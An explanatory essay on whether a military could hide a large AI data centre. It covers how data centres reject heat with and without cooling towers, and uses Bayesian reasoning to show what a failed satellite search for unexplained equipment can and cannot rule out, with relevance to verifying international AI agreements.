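# Missing Cooling Towers and Secret Military Data Centres: What Can Be Ruled Out and What Would Prove One Exists

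## The claim and the basics of a data centre

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Banks, universities, companies and governments all run them. The largest now serve artificial intelligence (AI) and draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Their size has led some people to suggest that a government, usually its military, runs a large computing facility that the public knows nothing about. Sceptics usually reply that computing on that scale gives off an enormous amount of heat, which has to be removed by cooling towers that evaporate water into moving air. These towers are big and stand outdoors, where satellites photograph them. The sceptics conclude that there is no secret facility, because nobody has pointed to any cooling towers that lack an explanation.

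The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation, according to Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, so people have some reason to ask whether a successor would be secret too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calls the comparison "somewhat inapt" because the cooling systems of the biggest AI sites are "hard to miss". Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database of such sites, makes the same point about the "massive chillers" they need.

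Epoch AI's claim is more careful than the popular one. It concerns sites near a gigawatt and cooling equipment in general, and concludes that such sites are hard to hide. The popular version leaves out the size, mentions only cooling towers, and rules out secret sites entirely.

### What the argument takes for granted

Written out in full, the popular version needs at least five premises:

Premise 1: A large computing facility gives off heat in proportion to the electricity it uses.

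Premise 2: That heat leaves through cooling towers.

Premise 3: A person looking at a picture of the site would notice the towers and understand what they serve.

Premise 4: Somebody has looked at the places where the facility might be.

Premise 5: Whoever found it would have told the public.

Only Premise 1 is a matter of physics. Premise 2 is a generalisation about engineering, and it fails for the many data centres that release their heat to the air through fans and refrigeration units. Premise 4 is about effort, and the best public effort is partial. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's coverage at 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%. Premise 5 is doubtful because an intelligence service that locates a rival's site has good reasons to keep the discovery secret.

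The claim also leaves "large" undefined, though a one-megawatt facility and a thousand-megawatt one leave very different traces. "Secret" seems to mean that nobody has noticed the building, but a government can keep several other things about its computing secret.

### Inside the building

The computers stand in long rows of racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. In an AI data centre, GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many calculations at once, do most of the work. One common rack from the chipmaker Nvidia, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 of them. According to Epoch AI, it uses more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, on about half a square metre of floor. Racks for other purposes commonly use about a tenth of that power. The data centre also contains ordinary processors, storage and the switches that carry data between racks.

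Designers pack the chips tightly because the chips must exchange data constantly while training a model. Copper cables reach about three metres and the cheaper types of optical cable about fifty (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *100,000 H100 Clusters*). Longer links cost considerably more. This is why a big training system tends to sit on one campus and release its heat in one place.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. The current that switches a processor's transistors meets resistance and warms the metal, and almost none of the energy is stored. Astrid Wynne of TechBuyer, quoted in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, puts the share that goes into generating data at less than 0.1 percent. Microsoft (2026) uses the round figure of one megawatt-hour of heat for each megawatt-hour of electricity. More efficient chips perform more calculations per megawatt,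 but the power they draw still heats the building, and the operator has to remove that heat for as long as the machines run.

In modern AI data centres, a liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up heat and transfers it to a loop of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. In the last step, called heat rejection, the heat passes to the air, water or ground outside. The whole argument depends on this step. Epoch AI's explainer describes two common arrangements. One pairs a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, with a cooling tower. The other uses an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air across its own coils and has no tower.

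### What stands outside

From the road, a data centre looks much like a warehouse without windows. Three kinds of equipment around it, taken together, give it away, and Epoch AI relies on them when it examines satellite pictures:

- Cooling equipment, on the roof or along the walls, which usually appears from above as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row beside the building and take over if the main supply fails.
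- A substation, where the high-voltage supply steps down to a voltage the site can use. In the United States it is typically an open grey lot full of metal frames and transformers. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

The combination matters more than any single item, since hospitals have generators and factories have substations. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says that a building of the right size with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. The guide also warns that these patterns are guidelines and that their arrangement varies a good deal between sites.

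Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* describes a reporter's tour of a test hall in Virginia, where the cooling fans produced "demented white noise", and of a campus under construction nearby that may eventually hold 13 data centres. The reporter counted almost 40 diesel generators attached to one building and saw several substations. The campus had no large cooling towers because the operator expects to use a cooling method that consumes more electricity and less water. A search for towers would therefore have missed this site, even though it was openly acknowledged and worth billions of dollars.

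### Power, computing and the megawatt scale

Two quantities describe the size of a data centre: how much electricity it uses and how much computing it can do.

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone, in megawatts (MW). The facility as a whole needs more, and power usage effectiveness, or PUE, expresses the difference:

PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. In its full-load estimates, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. Cooling uses most of the non-computing electricity, 60 to 80% by a rule of thumb from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and data-centre industries. So a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 uses 30 MW for everything else, including roughly 18 to 24 MW for cooling.

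The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023. Epoch AI defines it as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training. Newer chips can be faster, so a site may need far fewer than 100,000 of them to reach 100,000 H100e.

Patel and Nishball worked out how much power 100,000 actual H100s need. Each chip draws 700 watts, or 70 MW in total. The rest of each server, including its ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, adds about 575 watts per chip, or 57.5 MW. Storage, switches and other shared equipment add about 10% more. These parts add up to 140 MW, though Patel and Nishball give the total as about 150 MW. Counting only the chips would therefore miss about half of the IT power. These figures cover only IT equipment.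 With a PUE between 1.3 and 1.4, the whole site would need 195 to 210 MW at full load.

The sum holds for that generation of chip. Dividing the IT power of some current sites by their computing capacity, both as estimated by Epoch AI and, for the Chinese site, in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, gives quite different ratios:

| Site | Computing (H100e) | IT power | MW per 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
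| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 81 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 85 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 127 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | 210 |

A government with the best chips could therefore do the same computing with well under half the power and heat of one that depends on Huawei's older chips. For quick estimates, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 10 MW for 10,000 H100e, which is within this range.

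A gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, supplies around a million American homes, so 150 MW supplies about 150,000. El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory when Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024, needs 30 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container and draw about 0.1 MW. Colossus 2 draws almost ten thousand times as much power as that container, so a sound argument about one may be worthless when applied to the other.

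### Four claims about secrecy

"The military has a secret data centre" can mean at least four things, and people often switch between them during a discussion.

The boldest version of the claim is that the building itself is hidden, perhaps underground or under water, so that outsiders do not know it exists. A more modest version is that the building is in plain view but its function is hidden, so that what looks like a factory or a depot is full of computers. Both describe a covert site, meaning a facility whose existence or computing function someone deliberately conceals. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a state could disguise a building more easily than hide one, mainly because ordinary deliveries and staff attract little attention. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International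 Agreements About AI Development*, think cooling equipment may be the key feature that separates data centres from other industrial buildings in satellite images, though they doubt that such images can separate AI data centres from other data centres.

Classified use, by contrast, is secret work in a facility that is publicly known. A ministry might rent part of a commercial data centre, for example. Any cooling towers would be in full view but wouldn't show who the customer was, so the number of towers is not evidence for or against classified use. Outsiders often don't know who uses a data centre even when the work is purely commercial. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much they use.

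Finally, a military base may be known to have a computing centre, but its size may be in dispute, such as whether it runs 5 MW of equipment or 150 MW. The outdoor equipment is then rough evidence of the centre's capacity. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all difficult to determine from satellite pictures. FAS reports their view but partly disagrees, holding that pictures can support broad estimates of capacity.

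"Undeclared site", by contrast, is a legal term for a facility that a state should have reported under an agreement but did not. It may be covert, or it may be a large and obvious building that the state left off its list.

### Why states want to know

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, and most of these proposals rely on controlling the chips. Inspectors can watch the data centres that a state declares, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that they must also account for all use of the known sites and, separately, establish that no hidden ones exist. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden capacity the part most likely to fail as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. The lowest monitoring threshold among the proposals they compare is 16 H100 chips, which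 would never need a cooling tower. If the search fails, inspectors see only what each party chooses to show them.

Deterrence is a second reason a state needs to locate a rival's computing, with or without a treaty. Teague and colleagues note, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that deterrence depends on being able to do this. A state that threatens to disable a dangerous AI project has to know where the project runs, and its rival has to believe that it knows.

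Targeting a data centre requires still more information. An attacker needs to know the location and have some confidence that the building holds the computers in question and that they make up a large share of the total, since destroying one site achieves little if the work can move to another. Teague and colleagues cite the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines to show that an attacker can strike infrastructure on this scale and that it is difficult to prove afterwards who did it. The risk of such an attack also gives a government a reason to hide a data centre even if no treaty forbids it.

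## When a missing sign counts as evidence

The sceptics infer that secret data centres do not exist because nobody has seen unexplained cooling towers. This seems to contradict a popular motto, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 after inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. A believer in secret data centres could use it to argue that the lack of unexplained cooling towers is not evidence against them.

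Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false in many ordinary cases. For example, if there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, the owner has some reason to think that no bear has come by recently. The philosopher Douglas Walton had already pointed out that such arguments depend on an unstated premise, in this case that a bear would have left tracks the owner would have seen. The argument is sound if that premise is certain, and worthless if the owner would have seen nothing either way. Most real cases fall between these extremes and need probabilities.

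### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new observation should change a person's confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false:

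likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

In this case the observation is that a search found no unexplained cooling towers. Let d be the chance that the search would have found them if the site existed. The chance of finding nothing in spite of the site is then 1 − d. If there is no site, the search is certain to find nothing, provided that the searchers check and dismiss their false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore simply 1 − d, and a prior probability p becomes

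p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

When d is 1, the probability of the claim falls to zero, and Walton's sound argument applies. When d is 0, the probability does not change. Between these values, a missing sign lowers the probability more the more strongly the sign was expected.

Strictly, then, the motto is true only when the search had no chance of succeeding. Elliott Sober, a philosopher who wrote in 2009 about what missing fossils show, offers a plausible reason why people keep repeating it. The evidence was often unlikely to turn up anyway, so its absence makes so little difference that calling it no evidence seems harmless. Even the geologist Dugald Bell, whom an 1895 article credits with the motto, relied on a high d in 1897 when he argued that the sea could not have covered a region because it would have left traces all over the country.

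Stephens adds that a missing sign counts as evidence only if somebody has searched for it. A cabin owner who never looks outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so seeing none is not evidence either way.

Another way to defend the motto is to reserve the word "evidence" for inferences that rest on objective probabilities. On that view, a failed search for a secret data centre gives only reasons for doubt, since nobody has measured how often such searches succeed. Brewer (2024), by contrast, argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that researchers studying the early Earth are right to treat missing traces as evidence, even though they can seldom expect to find much. Doing so makes them examine their other assumptions, such as whether the traces would have survived. This is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't make the conclusion more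 probable. The same approach seems useful in the dispute about data centres. If someone replies that the secret site has no towers, a sceptic can ask where the heat goes instead and look for that.

### The chance of seeing the towers

A search finds a site by its cooling towers only if the site has towers, they are visible from above, and someone has looked there and recognised them. The chance of detection is the product of these three factors:

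d = P(has towers) × P(visible, if it has towers) × P(someone has looked, if they are visible)

The first factor depends on engineering. The Virginia campus with no large cooling towers would score close to zero on it, despite its size.

Public health research provides some measurements of how often a search of aerial pictures finds the cooling towers visible in them. Cooling towers can spread Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, so health departments look for them in aerial pictures during outbreaks. Wong, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations*, trained a program to do this. It found 95% of the visible towers in test pictures from New York and Philadelphia, and 87% in Athens, Georgia, a city not included in its training. These percentages leave out towers that no aerial picture shows.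 The program also cannot identify towers with fans on their sides or towers under a cover.

The third factor is the hardest to estimate, partly because some people search more carefully than others. Wong and colleagues asked four epidemiologists, all experienced at spotting cooling towers, to search the same 45 blocks of Manhattan. They took between 55 and 125 minutes, and their counts ranged from 269 to 375. Even experts evidently miss towers that others would mark, or mark things that others would reject. A search also gives the public evidence only if somebody publishes the result. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that larger data centres are more likely to be reported than the many below 100 MW.

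### Two worked cases

The inputs below are invented to show how the argument works, and nobody has measured them. Both cases start from a prior probability of 10%.

Suppose the claim is about a small or disguised site. It has a 40% chance of having cooling towers, a 90% chance that any towers are visible from above, and a 50% chance that someone has looked there:

0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18

The likelihood ratio is 0.82. Finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to about 8.4%, which would hardly change anybody's mind.

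Now suppose the claim is about a gigawatt campus on the surface, and that the search is thorough and covers any external cooling equipment, including fans and chillers. Give the campus a 98% chance of having such equipment in view and the search a 95% chance of finding it:

0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93

The likelihood ratio is now 0.07, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.8%, or roughly 1 in 130.

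Much of the difference comes from widening the search beyond towers. If the same thorough search had looked only for towers, and the campus had a 40% chance of having any, d would have been 0.38 and the probability would have fallen only to 6.4%. So the popular argument can be weak even for a site that would be almost impossible to miss.

More searching has a limited effect. If someone looked everywhere a small site could be, the third factor would rise from 0.5 to 1, d would double to 0.36 and the probability would fall to 6.6%. Further searches for towers could not lower it more, because a site might have no visible towers. Treating ten partial surveys as ten independent tests would wrongly give 1.5%, because all ten would miss such a site.

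### False alarms

The opposite error is to conclude too much from finding a sign. Many ordinary buildings have cooling towers, as the Manhattan counts show. Other objects look similar enough that Wong and colleagues' program misclassified air-conditioning units, water towers and patio umbrellas as cooling towers.

Utah ran a version of this program over the state's towns and large buildings. Neemann (2023), in *Results Update*, reports that it marked 6,324 likely towers, but staff who checked them by eye confirmed only 1,561, about a quarter. In the New York and Philadelphia tests, about 90% of the program's detections were correct. At least part of the gap is probably due to the test pictures being full of towers, with 1,700 in 378 images, while most pictures of Utah presumably contained none. When towers are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false detections than true ones.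 Raising the program's threshold would remove some false detections but would also lose real towers, since a few detections with scores as low as 0.01 were genuine.

The 1,561 detections were confirmed only as cooling towers, so someone looking for a secret data centre would still have to work out what each tower serves.

A building that shows a suspicious sign is less likely to be a covert data centre when the search covers a whole country. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of them are covert data centres, and that a sign appears on 99% of covert sites and only 1% of other buildings. The search would mark about 59,000 other buildings along with the ten covert sites. Even with a likelihood ratio of 99, a marked building would have only about one chance in 6,000 of being a covert data centre.

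This problem is smaller for larger sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 943,000 American commercial buildings have an average draw above 25 kW, about as much as a cluster of 16 H100 chips with its cooling. Using that much electricity is therefore almost no evidence that a building contains such a cluster. At 150 MW and above, excluding data centres and cryptocurrency mines, Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories. All are in heavily documented industries, and an investigator could check every one. Large data centres are also fairly few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 worldwide above 10 MW, though the number has surely grown since.

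The absence of a sign can be stronger evidence than its presence. If 95% of large data centres had heavy outdoor cooling equipment, and so did 30% of the other big buildings in an area, finding the equipment at a building would multiply the odds that it is a data centre by only about 3, while finding none would divide them by about 14. For a leaked contract, presence is the stronger evidence. Most secret projects never produce one, so its absence means little, but an authentic one would be very hard to explain if the project did not exist.

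### Concealment and claims that cannot be tested

All of this assumes that the owner does not hide the signs. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same assumption in their detection estimates. They acknowledge that if a state actively hides its facilities, nobody can rule out even a site of 100,000 H100e with full confidence, though they still consider a site of that size difficult to conceal.

Stephens imagines that the cabin owner is staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear has visited, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the missing tracks no longer count as evidence. Missing signs of a data centre would not count as evidence either if a government hid every sign perfectly. Partial concealment moves the likelihood ratio only part of the way towards 1, and hiding one sign may leave others visible.

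Usually nobody knows whether the owner is hiding the site, so the claim has to cover both possibilities. If the 10% prior is split evenly, an open gigawatt campus and a small or disguised site each start at 5%. Applying the two worked cases, with the searches treated as a single failed effort, lowers the campus to about 0.4% and the disguised site to about 4.3%, for a total of 4.7%. The disguised site now accounts for over nine-tenths of the remaining probability. A believer who responds to a failed search by saying that the facility must be smaller or better hidden is therefore partly right, because that version has become more probable relative to the open campus. But the believer also has to accept that the claim as a whole has lost more than half its probability.

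Some people go further and treat the missing signs as proof of how good the concealment is. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, quotes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this lack "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it was the strongest reason to believe that sabotage was coming. The United States went on to intern Japanese Americans.

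Under probability theory, anyone who would have taken sabotage as confirmation cannot also take its absence as confirmation. The average of the probabilities after each possible search result, weighted by the chance of that result, must equal the probability before the search. Suppose the probability that a secret data centre exists is 10%, the search has a 5% chance of finding suspicious towers, and finding them would raise the probability to 50%. Then finding nothing must lower it to 7.9%.

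A believer can avoid the contradiction by saying that the concealment is perfect and no search could make any difference. This is consistent and might even be true, but it makes the claim untestable, and a failed search then gives the believer no reason to be more or less confident. To be testable, the claim has to specify in advance roughly how big the facility is, how it gets rid of its heat, where it might be, and which findings would count against it.

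### What a prior could rest on

The 10% prior in the worked cases is a placeholder. A real prior would need some basis in history, budgets or motives, and the available material doesn't establish a figure.

One option is to look at how often the government has led comparable projects. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sorts 35 American innovations into five groups. The government led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% of ambitious scientific projects and 78% of megaprojects, so the choice of group can more than triple the answer. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered these figures at a workshop and gave, on average, a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the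 United States builds one by 2035. The average 90% confidence interval was 11% to 61%. They gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project if it succeeded.

Multiplying 34% by 46% gives about 16%, but this is not a good prior because the forecast is about a future project that the government might well announce. The participants also thought the project would most likely take the form of a consortium of laboratories, which could work in publicly known data centres.

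Reported spending is also evidence. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a secret funding package to help agencies such as the NSA and the CIA obtain AI chips and infrastructure. If the summary is accurate, large-scale classified use of AI is more likely. It is weaker evidence that a huge covert site already exists, because it describes the package as a response to a chip shortage that had left the agencies dependent on a private company's models.

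*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses why an AI company might hide a period of very rapid progress. Some of the reasons, such as fear of theft by a rival state, would apply to a military too. The essay also gives reasons why secrecy might fail: employees leak, foreign intelligence agencies investigate, and the computing and energy needs are hard to hide. It concludes that a secret effort is somewhat unlikely but plausible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has tried to model covert projects in detail, says in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its team had different intuitions about them and that substantial uncertainty remains.

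Someone who starts from a low prior because a big site would be hard to hide, and then lowers it again because nobody has seen one, has counted much of the same evidence twice. The prior also has to match the claim. It should be high for the claim that the military does some classified computing somewhere, and much lower for the claim that it has a covert gigawatt campus.

People with very different priors can still agree on the likelihood ratio. Using the invented detection chances from the two worked cases, the results after finding nothing are:

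| Prior | Small or disguised site | Gigawatt surface campus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 6.5% |

After the failed search, the three people still disagree about the small site almost as much as before, but even the one who began at 50% now thinks the gigawatt campus is very unlikely to exist.

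## How data centres shed heat without cooling towers

The 40% chance of cooling towers used in the worked cases was only an illustration, but large sites without towers do exist, including some of the world's biggest AI data centres. Whether a site has towers depends on how its operator moves heat from the chips to the outdoors.

### From the chip to the outdoors

Heat leaves a chip through a piece of metal pressed against it. In an air-cooled server, the metal is a finned block called a heat sink, and fans blow air across it into the room. Indoor cooling units usually pass the hot air over coils of cold water, which absorbs the heat. In a liquid-cooled server, the metal is a plate with coolant running through it, and the coolant heats the building's water. In both designs, pumps carry the warmed water away.

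Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional hall that sends water to its indoor units at 7°C and gets it back at 13°C. The outside air is often warmer than this water, so the operator needs a chiller. Inside the chiller, a fluid called a refrigerant boils at a low temperature and absorbs heat from the water. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the surroundings. The vapour then gives up its heat in a condenser and turns back into liquid, which expands, cools and repeats the cycle.

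Many newer data centres run warmer than older ones. The largest cloud companies typically let air enter their servers at more than 30°C, so outdoor air is often cool enough for them to do without a chiller. The temperature they choose greatly affects what equipment stands outside the building.

### Towers and air-cooled chillers

In a system with towers, the chillers are usually indoors. They pass their heat to a separate loop of water that runs to a tower on the roof or beside the building. The tower sprays the water over a packing material. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest returns cooler. A large tower removes about 7 to 8 MW, and its most obvious feature from above is a very large round fan. Epoch AI describes a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Together, the towers can remove about 210 MW. The popular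 argument works well for a building like this one.

An air-cooled chiller is a single outdoor machine that refrigerates the water and releases the heat into the air. The largest model in one manufacturer's catalogue has 18 fans and provides up to 2 MW of cooling, drawing 500 kW to do so when the outside air is 35°C. Air-cooled chillers are less efficient than water-cooled ones, but they avoid the heavy water use that delays projects in dry or crowded areas. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, satellite pictures show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identifies as air-cooled chillers. Someone searching only for cooling towers could miss Abilene, even though it holds more than a million H100 equivalents.

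Specialists can mistake air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI did so at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin before learning what the units were.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site of 10,000 H100e, which gives off about 10 MW of heat, to use either an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. They consider a tower array on such a site conspicuous because the building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Their expectation rests partly on cost, since this kind of equipment becomes economic above 5 to 10 MW, but an operator can still choose something else. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show a QTS data centre with 48 MW of IT power and air-cooled chillers on its roof, a common arrangement among firms that rent out data centre space. Rows of chillers are also visible,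 so Koopmanschap and Barten may still be right that satellites can find sites of this size, but the argument can't depend on towers.

### Dry coolers and outside air

A dry cooler works much like a car radiator, as NVIDIA explains. Fans blow outside air across finned coils carrying warm liquid from the building. The cooler uses no refrigeration, so the liquid has to be warmer than the air. *Integrated Design Principles*, from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, notes that liquid cooling with warm water lets AI data centres use dry coolers and do without chillers. The move to liquid cooling may therefore lead to fewer towers.

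SemiAnalysis' *From Tokens to Burgers* counts around 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units for 400 MW of the IT capacity at Colossus 2 in Memphis, or about 1.5 MW of computing per unit. An adiabatic unit is similar to a dry cooler but has wet pads that cool the incoming air. Engineers sometimes call a dry cooler a "dry cooling tower", so people who disagree about whether a site has towers may only be using the word differently.

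Other operators leave out separate cooling machines and send outside air through the building. In Microsoft's 48 MW "Ballard" design, fans pull air in through filters, add moisture to cool it when necessary, pass it through the servers and push it out again. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show a Microsoft data centre near Phoenix, Arizona, that works this way. It has no cooling towers but evaporates water for much of the year, so heavy water use doesn't prove that a site has towers either. Meta uses similar air cooling in its H-shaped buildings. These are much larger than competitors' buildings with the same or more power, partly so that the fans can turn slowly.

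Amazon describes the same basic method: air comes in, picks up heat from the racks and goes out again. During hot hours, the company cools the incoming air by evaporating water into it. Amazon says it does this because chillers typically need 25 to 35% more electricity. At an Amazon campus in Manassas, Virginia, where the largest building has 50 MW of IT power, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could find no chiller, dry cooler or cooling tower outdoors. They believe the air enters through louvres (slatted openings) and leaves through fans on the roof.

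According to Epoch AI, a standard Amazon data centre with no obvious cooling fans outside can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The largest example is the gigawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the AI company Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. Epoch AI lists it as using direct air cooling instead of external cooling infrastructure. According to a 2026 fact sheet from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, its data centres in that county will use no water for cooling from October to March.

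Amazon's New Carlisle data centre uses air cooling on a gigawatt scale. This contradicts Epoch AI's explainer, which argues that AI data centres concentrate so much heat that the cooling equipment has to go outside, and that blowing air out of the sides of the building is not enough. Air cooling may not work there for much longer, because Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as more power goes into each rack. Amazon also says that air alone is no longer practical or economical for today's AI chips, and it has designed a liquid system that it can add to its data centres where needed.

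Epoch AI's forecast seems sound for companies that buy the densest racks available, but it is weaker for a government that accepts older or more widely spaced chips. Liquid cooling at the chip also doesn't determine what equipment stands outdoors, because the liquid can release its heat through either a dry cooler or a cooling tower.

### Rivers, the sea and heating networks

A data centre beside a river, a lake or the sea can pump in cold water, warm it in a heat exchanger and return it. From above, an observer might see an intake, a pumping station and an outfall, but no field of fans. Google cools a data centre in Finland with sea water, and Syria's covert reactor released its heat into the Euphrates. A few companies have put sealed servers under water. Epoch AI notes that hot water can harm river life and that American law regulates its discharge, so a civilian operator in the United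 States would probably need a permit, which investigators could look for.

Some of the heat can also warm nearby homes. A Nebius data centre in Finland sends its heat to a central heating station, which adds more heat if necessary and supplies households. This requires pipes and enough customers nearby. Demand for heating falls in summer while the computers keep running, so a large site would also need another way to shed heat.

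### What 100 MW of heat requires

A site that gives off 100 MW of heat in total, with a PUE of 1.3, would have about 77 MW of IT power, enough for roughly 95,000 H100e at Abilene's efficiency. Cooling equipment cannot reduce the total heat, and the electricity that drives the chillers and fans adds to it.

If moving air or water carries the heat away, the flow it takes is

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

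A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4.19 megajoules for each degree it warms, and one megawatt is one megajoule a second. If the water warms by 10°C, the site needs

100 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2.4 cubic metres of water a second

A cubic metre of air absorbs only about 0.0012 megajoules per degree. If the air warms by 15°C, the site needs

100 ÷ (0.0012 × 15) ≈ 5,500 cubic metres of air a second

That airflow would fill an Olympic swimming pool about twice every second. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb that servers need 165 to 170 cubic feet of air a minute per kilowatt, or about 8,000 cubic metres a second for 100 MW. This higher flow implies that the air warms by only about 10°C. Letting the air warm more reduces the flow needed but makes the exhaust hotter.

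Evaporation needs much less water than a river system because turning water into vapour takes so much energy, about 2.45 megajoules per kilogram. If evaporation removes all the heat from a 100 MW site, the site loses 41 kilograms of water a second, or about 3,500 cubic metres a day. Real systems use more. At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, which large sites with water-cooled chillers can exceed, the same site would use 4,800 cubic metres a day. Part of the difference is water that operators drain from the towers to stop minerals building up.

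Combining these flows with the equipment sizes above gives a rough idea of what each way of releasing 100 MW would look like:

| Final step | What carries the heat away | What stands outside |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | About 3,500 m³ of water evaporated a day | 13 to 15 large towers |
| Air-cooled chillers | About 5,500 m³ of air a second, warmed by 15°C | 40 units with 18 fans each |
| Dry coolers | The same flow of air | At least 50 units, each with more than 20 fans |
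| Outside air through the building | The same flow of air | About 2,750 m² of openings for intake and as much for exhaust |
| River, lake or sea | About 2.4 m³ of water a second, warmed by 10°C | Intake, pumps and outfall |

The number of chillers is 40 rather than 50 because a unit that provides 2 MW of cooling and draws 500 kW of power releases 2.5 MW of heat. The area of the openings is based on air passing through them at 2 metres a second, a light breeze.

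A large data centre without cooling towers still needs some other outlet for its heat. Checking whether a suspected site has any outlet big enough is a better test than looking for towers. If an investigator could establish that a building had no such outlet, that would rule out 100 MW of continuous computing there, regardless of what the building was made of or who owned it.

Passing the test proves much less, since steelworks and power stations also release heat on this scale. The test is also weaker for smaller sites. The openings at a 1 MW site would cover less than 30 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same air-cooled chillers as a data centre of that size.

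### Mines, bunkers and tunnels

People who believe in secret data centres often place them underground, and some real ones are there. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* lists a British nuclear-era bunker that Cyberfort now runs, Pionen in Sweden, Mount10's "Swiss Fort Knox" and Iron Mountain's underground sites in the United States. All are publicly known, and many such sites provide storage and cloud services, which need far less power per rack than AI. TeckNexus mentions the stable temperatures and the scope for liquid cooling, but doesn't explain where each site's heat finally goes. According to Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025), waste heat from a data centre in the bedrock under Helsinki warms thousands of homes, so the heat leaves through pipes to the city.

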